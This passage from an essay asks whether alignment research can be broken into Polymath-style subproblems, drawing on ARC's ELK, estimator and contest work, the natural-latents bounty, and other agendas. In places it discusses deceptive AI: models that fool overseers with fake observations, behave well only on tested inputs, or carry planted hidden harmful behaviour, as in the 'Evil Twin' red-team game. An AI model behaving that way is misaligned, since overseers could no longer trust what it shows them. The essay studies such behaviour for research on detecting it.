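The contest did not greatly change this mood. In the comments on ARC's results, Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not uncovered anything like a core obstruction. He thought the researchers were making rapid progress and put their chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to demand a strategy that worked for every possible model, because this excluded the most promising approaches.

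No worst-case solution followed. A theorem Friedl and colleagues published in 2026 explains part of the difficulty, but it came well after ARC's deadline, and they left the search for a solution to others. The lack of a solution does not show that Christiano's 50 per cent estimate was wrong, since one may exist that nobody has found. The hope of significant progress within a year is harder to judge, because ARC had not said what would count as significant.

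Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. By then its researchers were trying to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives about a 10 per cent chance that they will achieve their most ambitious goals before AI systems make their work obsolete. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier 50 per cent, which was about whether ELK could be solved at all. He describes the current work as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. By contrast, the researchers working on ELK could often refute a strategy in an afternoon's discussion, but each refutation left open whether the next strategy would work.

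## Faithful subproblems: what is kept when a concern becomes a conjecture

ARC's researchers had found counterexamples to strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but these did not give them a statement to prove. From 2022 they looked for mathematical problems underlying ELK. Several of these were precise enough for people outside ARC to work on, which made them far more like Polymath problems than ELK was. It was less clear how much solving them would help with ELK.

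### Precise problems and faithful ones

A subproblem is faithful only if solving it would count as progress on the original problem, and a precise subproblem may not meet this condition. For example, one could ask for a proof that the SmartVault's AI predicts its camera footage to within 1 per cent. The proof would not help anyone find out whether the diamond is still there, because the AI can predict a fake image just as accurately.

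Polymath8's subproblems were precise and faithful. Participants could use theorems to turn a better estimate into a smaller *k*, and a smaller *k* into a smaller *H*, the upper bound they were trying to reduce. Nobody had to argue that reducing *k* mattered. In alignment, the link between a subproblem and the original concern is usually an argument about what researchers will be able to do next. People can check a solution to the subproblem and still disagree about that argument.

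### From the diamond to the presumption of independence

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem that ARC called central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that if you know of no connection between two things, you should estimate as though there were none.

A further argument can overturn a reasonable estimate, but not a valid proof. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are even and 25 are prime. Someone who knew only this would expect a quarter of the even numbers, or 12.5, to be prime. The estimate falls to 1 once they learn that every even number above 2 is divisible by 2 and so cannot be prime.

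A heuristic estimator is a program that would reason like this about any formally defined quantity. It takes a quantity *Y* and a set of arguments π, and returns G(*Y* | π), which ARC's *Research update* describes as a "subjective expected value". If *Y* is the number of even primes up to 100, G is 12.5 given only the two counts, and 1 once π includes the friend's remark. Mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as a proof, but nobody has comparable rules for arguments of this kind, and ARC wanted to find some.

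The hope was that such arguments would show why a model makes a prediction. The prediction-market question *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* quotes the 2022 paper's example of a model that predicts a smiling face on camera. The model may predict this because it expects a smiling person to be there, or it may do so through a very different mechanism.

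In the SmartVault, the explanation for a prediction of a reassuring video would normally involve a real diamond. If that explanation stopped accounting for the prediction, people could treat the case as suspicious. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It already differs from the original problem, because people would learn from an alarm that something unusual had produced the video, but not what had happened to the diamond.

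### The matrix-completion prize

In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about matrices. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* describes them as self-contained, and entrants did not need to know anything about AI.

One question was whether a fast algorithm can tell if a partly filled table has a consistent completion. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. The missing correlation between X and Z must then be at least 0.62. Filling in 0.5 would give X − 1.8Y + Z a variance of −0.24, but a variance cannot be negative. A table that implies no negative variance for any combination is called positive semidefinite.

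The questions came from one of the simplest cases in which ARC had no good heuristic estimator. ARC said it wanted to reason about quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output. An estimator given only some of a table's entries was not supposed to imply a negative variance anywhere.

Nobody solved either problem completely. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three awards of $500: one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis, and one to Shalev Ben-David for showing how to reduce the question to computing a known mathematical quantity.

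*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, January 2024) presents solutions to a weaker version of ARC's problems. ARC had wanted the running time to grow with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra decimal place would add a fixed amount of work. The running time of Angell's solutions grows polynomially with the precision, so each extra decimal place multiplies the work.

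By then Neyman had proved that no fast estimator could meet ARC's other requirements and also give a non-negative estimate whenever it had a general proof that the quantity was never negative. The proof holds unless P = PP, which few complexity theorists believe. ARC had therefore relaxed the requirement, so that the estimator had to avoid a negative variance for a particular combination only after somebody had supplied the proof for that combination. It could leave the 0.5 in the table until somebody raised the case of X − 1.8Y + Z, and would then have to change it.

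A reduction in *k* remained useful to Polymath8 until somebody found a better one. Angell answered an exact question after the reason for asking it had partly disappeared. The contest was still useful to ARC because the difficulty of the problems helped it decide which requirement to give up. The LessWrong participants had faced a similar choice with Arrow's theorem, but none of them had the authority to make it.

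### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's next public problem started from an idea of Gowers's. In a paper about why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove, he proposed that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, there ought to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a formal conjecture, which ARC's researchers formulated in 2023 and published in 2025.

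The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map each 3*n*-bit string to a 3*n*-bit string and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros, so about a thousand would. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

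According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice about it, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice leads the program to accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

So whenever a circuit has this property, someone could in principle point to a structure that makes the property unsurprising. A version with no exceptions would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC considers its weaker version new and natural.

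ARC discarded two earlier versions of the conjecture. In one, the supposed coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always gives 1. Many random circuits have a constant output, so this need not be surprising, and a checker could test it by trying a few random inputs, without using any advice. In the other, the circuit has several output bits and never produces all zeros. Trying random inputs is no longer enough to check this, but it still need not be surprising, because many random circuits have a constant output. ARC said it would revise the conjecture again if somebody found another trivial solution.

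Outsiders responded to the conjecture with mathematical results. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that a wide random neural network gives nearly independent outputs exactly when the function its neurons apply is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. It proposes such networks as a setting for the conjecture that is closer to AI.

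These results leave the conjecture open. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. People might find a checking program that seems to work but never be able to prove that it does. The conjecture is therefore a weaker target than Polymath1 had, though it is stated just as exactly.

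A proof would also be some distance from the diamond. For it to help with ELK, at least three other things would have to be true:

- Trained neural networks would have to resemble these circuits, in that their surprisingly good performance also has a short explanation.
- Somebody would have to be able to find the explanation, since the conjecture promises only that one exists.
- The explanation would have to help people notice when a familiar prediction has an unfamiliar cause.

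A refutation would have a more direct effect. ARC wrote that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. The conjecture is therefore more useful as a test of ARC's plan than as a part of it. But the test would not be conclusive, because ARC could decide that it had written down the wrong conjecture.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) attributes unusually fast progress that year to the more specific goal of estimating a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who could only run the system would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate how often all three occur together. According to a summary of *Competing with sampling*, someone who knew the conditions were independent could use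 about three million trials for each and multiply the results.

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour.

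Winer's example is estimating the share of numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you test 100 numbers at random and 60 of them do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent for the whole range. A mechanistic method might instead presume that half of all numbers do, and that the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for any other. The 60 successes are ten more than expected, so the new estimate is ten more than half the numbers in the range, which is much closer to the truth. The difference matters for alignment because a deceptive system might behave well on every input that people try.

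*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simple layered networks with random weights. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average over 100 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues use such formulas layer by layer, tracking averages, correlations between neurons, and further quantities that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

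They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, their method can reach a given accuracy in time proportional to the width *n*, whereas sampling takes time proportional to *n*². The proof assumes that the target error is small enough and that the neurons apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate when they had four. With eight, the most detailed version was less accurate than sampling.

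Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly two in a million with an error below 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such events.

This is the strongest technical result to come from ARC's formal work since ELK, but it is about untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees apply only to random networks. *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC moved to these simpler networks after earlier work on estimating rare outputs. The move made the problem easier but took it further from the systems people worry about.

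### A contest with a falling score

In 2026 ARC gave outsiders something close to Polymath8's *H*. It organised a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions, in which entrants had to predict the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of computation. The leaderboard ranked entries by squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, subject to a minimum, with the lowest score first. Entrants could use any method that followed the rules, including sampling and help from language models, though the organisers expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

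In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the entrant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods with help from a language model. Purely mechanistic methods did poorly on this phase's networks, which were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best documented entries mainly ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, and one had about a quarter of the error of the organisers' plain sampling.

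Team Puffi submitted entries of both kinds. Its mechanistic entry used a new way of compressing information between layers, which in one comparison cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent. Its other entry relied mainly on chosen inputs and scored about 18 times better. Someone who looked only at the leaderboard would have had no reason to study the mechanistic entry.

A better score could come from work that contributed little to ARC's larger aim, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improved ARC's understanding. ARC would choose the winners at its own discretion, and was less interested in methods that depended heavily on sampling or careful tuning. Polymath8, by contrast, did not need a judge to decide whether a smaller *k* was the right kind of improvement.

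The score is an imperfect test of the matching sampling principle, which is a claim about what methods exist. If mechanistic methods can always match sampling, the best of them should eventually win, but the contest compared only those that people found within a few weeks. The shape of the networks also affected the comparison. In jamesrahenry's measurements, a basic mechanistic method and plain sampling were about equal at the first phase's width and depth, and wider networks favoured the mechanistic method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks four times as wide and half as deep for the second phase.

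The score prizes gave people a reason to keep their methods secret. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The two lowest scores disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescoring, and no published technique could explain their accuracy.

Among the people who published, the forum worked rather like a Polymath project. The entrant pranay212 assembled a method largely from parts that other teams had described. Another entrant, kaileh57, proved for an idealised version of the networks that no fixed set of 66,048 inputs could do more than about 0.02 per cent better than the one several teams had used, unless some inputs had negative weights. Others could use this result to rule out a whole line of search, which made it a module in the Polymath sense. When jamesrahenry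 listed the gain from one technique as about 5 per cent, another entrant showed that the gain shrank to about 1 per cent when the technique was combined with a second one, and jamesrahenry accepted the correction.

One entrant, andrei_bulzan, used language models to write the whole submission and suspected that using them might explain why so many teams arrived at similar constructions. If so, a larger crowd would bring less variety than expected for its size.

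### The parts of ARC's plan that others can take on

Estimators for random networks are only one part of ARC's plan. Its researchers hope to watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They could then train the model to lower that estimate. They want to watch the training partly because of the scrambling problem from the ELK contest, since a finished network could obscure its own workings. The table summarises Winer's account of each part.

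| Ingredient | State in 2026 | Can outsiders work on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for random systems | Exact problems, some of them solved | Yes, with a different type of system for each academic field |
| Structure that training adds | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | ARC wants good toy examples |
| Real-world inputs | Bounded technical questions that ARC has barely begun | Not yet, because they require too much background |
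| A definition of good behaviour | The most neglected part | Few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No mathematical statement | Nobody at ARC can spell out how it would work |

Work on estimators is the easiest part of ARC's research to share, but it is also the furthest from ELK's original question of whether the diamond is still in the vault. Winer calls this work "extremely parallelizable" and says that ARC still learns something important from each new type of network. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which once linked heuristic arguments to ELK, is mostly on hold.

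The original difficulty comes up again elsewhere in the plan, because estimating how often a system will cause a catastrophe requires a mathematical definition of catastrophe. Winer describes the problem of distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good. This is very close to the difference between a safe diamond and a reassuring video. ARC has made the estimation problem exact by leaving this distinction for later.

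That is a reasonable way to do research, since a method that fails on random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones. But outsiders can therefore solve many of ARC's problems without making progress on the hard part of ELK. People who want to work on the less settled ingredients may need a different kind of contact, such as the two-week visit described in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), which began with an invitation from Winer.

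### Experiments in which researchers know the truth

Researchers can also make ELK manageable by training a model to give false answers or behave badly on purpose. They then know the truth and can measure how often a method uncovers it. They must again assume a connection to real systems, but they can test the method without first agreeing on a theory of explanation.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) reports a related experiment in the form of a game. A red team gave one model a hidden harmful behaviour, and a blue team with little or no information about it had to identify the compromised model. Some of the blue team's methods were based on adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a model fail. With image-recognition networks, these methods identified the compromised model 100 per cent of the time when the red team provided hints. Other techniques gave more varied results. Few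 of these methods carried over to language models, and the blue team needed some hint about the type of bad behaviour to expose it.

A perfect score in this game is much weaker than a solution to ELK. The blue team knew that one of the models was compromised, and the red team had chosen a behaviour that people could describe. In ARC's worst case, nobody knows whether anything is wrong, and the AI may think in concepts that people lack. The blue team also had to choose between models, whereas an ELK reporter has to answer particular questions truthfully.

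Unlike ARC's work on random networks, experiments like this study models that have learned a task and really do hide something. But they offer no guarantee, because an experimenter can report only how a method did against the deceptions that somebody thought to plant, whereas ARC's breaker could reject a strategy because of one conceivable failure.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to spread the work across established fields. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). OpenAI's £5.6 million and contributions from Microsoft and others helped raise the total to over £27 million, according to the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project awarded this money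 to more than 60 projects in its first round and offers researchers from any discipline up to £1 million each.

The institute's alignment team had planned to derive subproblems from safety cases. A safety case could in principle do for alignment what the rule connecting *k* and *H* did for Polymath8, because it would state in writing how each result supports the claim that a system is safe. Critics could then attack the connection as well as the result. The fund's own goals are much broader. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, and how to design systems that do not try. Applicants therefore have to do much of the work of finding a faithful subproblem themselves.

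One early product is the paper by Wu and colleagues, a substantial result that the project helped to fund. It came from the organisation that posed the problem, so it is not evidence that researchers in other fields can take such problems over. The work of Angell, Ben-David, Dunbar and Aaronson is better evidence of that, because it grew out of problems that ARC had simply published.

### What AI provers change

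A shortage of people to prove conjectures may soon matter much less. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson discussed it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Gowers had written in May that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had led him to raise his estimate of what such systems can do in mathematics by a fairly large amount. AI systems have done less well where the task is not to prove an exact statement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. If AI can easily prove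 a conjecture once somebody has stated it, the main difficulty becomes stating one that is worth proving. AI provers can help with that too, for example by quickly finding trivial solutions like the one that spoiled ARC's earliest version of the no-coincidence conjecture. But a proof about random networks is equally far from the diamond problem whether a person or a machine finds it, and nobody has yet written a conjecture about mechanistic anomaly detection that a machine could try to prove.

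## Framing: does progress depend on one researcher's view of the problem?

ARC's researchers discarded two versions of the no-coincidence conjecture, a choice outsiders could not easily have made without knowing what the conjecture was for. The main rival to the Polymath argument is that conceptual progress consists mostly of such choices, which depend on one person's changing view of the problem.

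### What counts as a framing

A framing turns a concern into a particular problem, so changing the framing changes which answers count, whereas changing the notation does not. Polymath1's participants could have used 0, 1 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and every proof would still have been valid.

Leadership and research taste are also different from framing. Tao kept Polymath8 organised, but the question about prime gaps was much older than the project. Research taste is a sense of which problems and methods are worth trying. A researcher can have excellent taste without yet having a framing, and can prove a theorem with little taste for the subject once the problem has been stated. Gowers or Tao was central to every successful Polymath project, but this is weak evidence that the projects depended on their framing. It could equally reflect their organising or their mathematical skill.

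### The argument for dependence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The hardest part of conceptual research is choosing what to formalise.
2. A good choice rests on knowledge that the researcher cannot yet write down.
3. The researcher's view changes faster than other people can learn it.
4. So helpers work on yesterday's problem, and the researcher may no longer need the answer when it arrives.

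Yudkowsky has said bluntly that few people have the necessary knowledge. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and wrote that agreeing with it did not make a reader his peer. A peer would need "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", and he thought that finding and fixing the list's mistakes took the same ability. Apparently nobody else had written such a list in the previous five years, while he was busy with other things.

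That silence is weak evidence, because others may have disagreed with Yudkowsky, and he conceded that someone might have had the knowledge without being able to write it up. His claim about finding mistakes is also doubtful as a general rule, since Pudlák refuted one of Gowers's hopes in Polymath9 without having originated the approach.

There is better evidence that such knowledge is hard to pass on, though one person's effort can make it shareable. Nate Soares of MIRI recalled trying to explain to John Wentworth, a researcher who publishes mainly on LessWrong, a flaw in one of Wentworth's technical claims. Wentworth did not get the point the first few times, when Soares put it abstractly, but accepted it after Soares simplified the claim.

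In the 2022 instalment of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, Wentworth recommended that people "always make unilateral plans", because he had often seen people make plans for a "we" that was never going to carry them out. His argument is about how organisations behave, and it would apply even if everyone understood the problem perfectly.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's programme is about natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would learn because of how the world is structured. His standard example is a gas in a box. Any uncertainty about the molecules grows with every collision, so the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are soon the only facts useful for prediction. An alien studying the gas would arrive at the same three quantities. If many human concepts are like this, an AI system's internal concepts may correspond to ours, which would make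 the translation problem at the centre of ELK easier.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the question precise in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents predict the same observations equally well but use different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that certain conditions guarantee that one agent's latents are a function of the other's, and that no more general conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions.

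For two observations X and Y, write I(X; Y | Λ) for the information X gives about Y once you already know the latent Λ, and H(Λ | X) for the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X. A "stochastic" natural latent makes three quantities small:

- I(X; Y | Λ), so that Λ accounts for nearly all the connection between X and Y;
- I(Λ; Y | X), so that Y says almost nothing about Λ that X has not already said;
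- I(Λ; X | Y), the same condition with X and Y exchanged.

A "deterministic" natural latent keeps the first condition but replaces the others with the stronger requirement that H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) both be small. Either observation alone then nearly determines Λ.

Suppose a hidden coin toss selects one of two blocks, {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and X and Y are then picked independently at random from that block. The block is a perfect deterministic natural latent, because either number is enough to identify it, and X and Y are independent given the block. If we add the result of an unrelated coin toss to the latent, the stochastic conditions still hold exactly, since the toss is independent of X and Y. But knowing X now leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent, so it is no longer deterministic. Removing the toss fixes this, and such a repair is always possible when the errors are exactly zero.

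With small errors it is much less obvious. Let X and Y each be hundreds of rolls of the same biased die. The bias explains nearly all the connection between them, but no number of rolls determines its later decimal places. Rounding the bias brings it closer to deterministic, but if you round too much, it no longer explains enough of the connection between X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an acceptable compromise always exists. In its later form, the conjecture is that there is a constant *C* such that, if some stochastic natural latent has total error ε, some deterministic one has total error at most *C*ε.

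They wanted the deterministic version partly because any two such latents for the same observations are approximately equivalent, as they showed in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. According to the post that introduced the 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, an earlier version used stochastic latents and needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. The conjecture would let them drop the caveat without narrowing the theory.

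Rewriting these conditions as graphs, which Wentworth and Lorell usually prefer, changes only the notation, but replacing I(Λ; Y | X) with H(Λ | X) changes the framing because some latents no longer qualify.

### Who solved the bounty problem

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and several readers tried to find one. Someone advised one of these readers not to build the new latent directly from the observations, but later conceded that this advice was wrong.

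Nobody else claimed the money. In August, Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

Two outsiders, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, then worked through the proof as a project at Dovetail, Altair's research group. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how they had hoped to improve the constant but, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

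The lemma concerns a latent about which two observations carry nearly the same information. If you discard the latent and draw a replacement using only one of the observations, the replacement's error is supposedly at most nine times the original error. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell first shrank all the errors by making the latent blank most of the time. They then used an approximation that requires the ratio between two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1. But the shrinking reduces both sets of probabilities together, so it doesn't change their ratio. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.0002 and 0.0001, which makes the difference tiny but leaves one double the other.

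Harwood and Gillen had a counterexample with a ratio above 10, and with Lorell's help they strengthened it until it ruled out any fixed bound on the ratio. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and put them down to numerical error. One of the two outsiders had done the same and spent a day looking for a bug before believing the result.

The comments that followed looked much more like Polymath1 than the ELK contest did. Wentworth and Lorell posted numbered updates as they worked. They thought the flaw was more than 80 per cent likely to be fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory", suggested a different measure of error, and stated a new conjecture that might rescue the proof. Lorell soon refuted the conjecture's most general form numerically, and an exchange with a language model helped them prove a narrower version.

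The outsiders also questioned a proposed change to the framing. Wentworth and Lorell were considering measuring errors only by their effect on predictions, ignoring the latents inside an agent's model. Harwood and Gillen doubted this was necessary, because in every case they had tried, the best deterministic latent was within a factor of two of the best stochastic one. Another reader thought the new measure might miss errors that mattered when an agent made predictions after learning the latent.

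By January 2026 Harwood and Gillen had almost proved the conjecture for two fair coins that may be correlated. Suppose the coins match 89 per cent of the time. A constant latent leaves about 0.5 bits of shared information between them unexplained. A latent that copies one coin explains all the shared information, but the other coin leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the latent. In Harwood and Gillen's searches, no deterministic latent did noticeably better than the better of these two, and the best stochastic latent never outperformed it by more than a factor of about 1.82.

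They had hoped that constant and copying latents would be enough in general. A commenter ruled this out with two strings of 2*k* random bits, identical in the first half and independent in the second. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but the constant latent and both copies have errors of *k* bits. Anyone can check this counterexample without an opinion about natural abstractions.

In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture with a constant of 1,771, after working for about a month with language models and the proof checker Lean. Another researcher had independently formalised the same conjecture, and the proof worked for that version too. Others used AI systems to reduce the constant to 698 and later to 96, and somebody else proved a bound for any number of observations. A further contribution gave a lower bound of about 1.948 for the best possible constant.

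So outsiders had learned the framing well enough to refute its founders' main proof, improve their theorem and extend it. Harwood and Gillen had also been right that the theorem could still hold with the original error measure. This is strong evidence against the idea that contributors need the founder's unwritten knowledge. The founders' intuition had misled them about the lemma, and they found this out because they had written it down.

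### Was it yesterday's problem?

The objection that helpers arrive too late is stronger. At the end of 2025, Wentworth reported in that year's instalment of *The Plan* that he and Lorell had shifted their main focus from natural latents to finding the next "foothold", which was still "wide open". They wanted to know, for example, which representations of a concept are natural and what general form the laws relating high-level quantities take. The proof of the conjecture came eight months later. One person who worked on the bound said they did not think the problem was especially important to the wider agenda, but that it had been a fun challenge.

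The theorem came late, but it was still useful because it filled a gap that Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged in their paper. By then, however, they were no longer stuck on that gap.

The yearly posts also show how quickly a working view can change. In 2022 Wentworth's main hypothesis linked sudden jumps in what neural networks learn to phase changes in physics, and he warned that it "could easily go out the window in another few weeks". At that pace, a newcomer would hardly have time to learn a hypothesis before he dropped it.

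The broader questions lasted much longer. In the 2023 instalment of *The Plan*, Wentworth explains that he aims at "robust bottlenecks", obstacles that many different plans would have to overcome, and his account of abstraction as one of them hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 he came to think that corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, was worth considering as a target for the first superhuman systems, though giving AI systems human values remained his main long-term goal. He said this change had not affected his daily research, which suggests that a researcher's view can change while the problem stays the same.

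Wentworth once expected many more people to join him. In 2022 he gave a 40 per cent chance that within a year or two the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He ran a training programme that he thought saved participants at least three years of repeating the same early mistakes. By the 2024 instalment of *The Plan* he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm and expected to do more of the work with Lorell alone. He estimated that working with Lorell had roughly tripled his own productivity. That is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that progress depends on one researcher's view of the problem, but it fits a weaker claim that a close partner can learn that view while a large group cannot.

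A researcher can learn a framing without accepting it. In the comments on the 2025 instalment of *The Plan*, one critic thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory when he should have studied particular words and observations closely. Another compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The proof of the conjecture does not address either objection, because both concern the choice of problem.

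### From Cartesian frames to finite factored sets

Garrabrant made a faster change of framing after his work on logical induction. In October 2020 he introduced Cartesian frames, which describe an agent by listing the options it could choose, the ways its environment could be, and the world that results from each combination. If someone can either take an umbrella or leave it, and the environment can be wet or dry, the frame has four possible worlds. Garrabrant used these frames to ask what an agent can control or observe without assuming where the boundary between the agent and the world lies.

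By May 2021 he had moved on to finite factored sets. These describe a set of possible worlds by independent factors, just as a grid reference picks out a square by its row and column. Each combination of factor values must give exactly one world. The "history" of a variable is the smallest collection of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

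Suppose one coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and a second copies it 90 per cent of the time. You see only the results, in no particular order. You cannot tell from the correlation which coin came first, even with Pearl's usual method, if the two coins are your only variables. But you can also define a third variable, whether the coins match. They match with probability 0.9 whether the first coin lands heads or tails, but with probability about 0.97 if the second lands heads and about 0.69 if it lands tails. The natural factors are therefore the first coin and the match. Together they determine the second coin, which must come later.

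Others did work on the framing Garrabrant had left. In September 2021, four months after presenting finite factored sets, he released a paper on the earlier framing, Cartesian frames, with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. This fits the idea that collaborators finish problems he has already moved on from, but the paper also made the earlier ideas available to people who had not followed his posts.

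Finite factored sets lasted longer. By late 2022 Garrabrant was writing instead about how agents should combine different goals and beliefs. Matthias Mayer and others continued working on factored sets, and in 2024 Mayer, Garrabrant and four colleagues published a generalisation that handles causes at several levels of detail, such as the pixels in an image and the objects they depict. Work on the framing had continued without its founder's full attention, although Garrabrant was still involved.

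### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's programme is the clearest counterexample to the premise that a founder's view must change too fast for others to follow. In 2018 Kosoy set out an agenda for basing alignment on the mathematics of learning. It aims to define what an aligned agent would achieve and then prove limits on the agent's "regret", which is how much worse it does than the best available strategy while it is still learning.

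Standard results of this kind usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is a true description of the world. But a program inside the world cannot store a complete description of something so much larger than itself, so Kosoy wanted hypotheses that could be partial. For instance, a partial hypothesis about a sequence of digits might specify that every second digit is 1 and leave the others unspecified.

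In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this into infra-Bayesianism. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges an action by its worst expected result across the set. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 40 to 70 per cent, and you can bet £10 on either side at even odds. The worst expected result is −£2 for a bet on heads and −£4 for a bet on tails, so the agent declines both. An agent with a single probability would expect to profit from one of the bets unless that probability was exactly one half.

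Kosoy published on incomplete hypotheses in 2017, and in 2025 Appel and Kosoy were still proving regret bounds for agents that use them. The framing stayed stable for those eight years, long enough for someone else to learn the problem and work on it, but outside work remained uncommon. Appel was a close collaborator for much of that time rather than one of a crowd, and newcomers had to absorb many new definitions before they could help.

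| Test | Natural latents | Finite factored sets | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did others prove results? | Yes, including strangers who had only read the posts | Yes, mostly with Garrabrant | Yes, mainly Appel |
| Did the problems last? | The broad ones did, but the main technical focus moved on | They replaced Cartesian frames within a year, then lasted | Yes, since 2017 |
| Did work continue without the founder? | On the bounty problem, after the founders' focus had moved | Partly | No real test, since Kosoy kept leading it |

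Three programmes are too few to show how common each pattern is. None of the founders left the field, so the three cases also don't clearly show whether a programme could survive without its founder.

### Writing framings for other people

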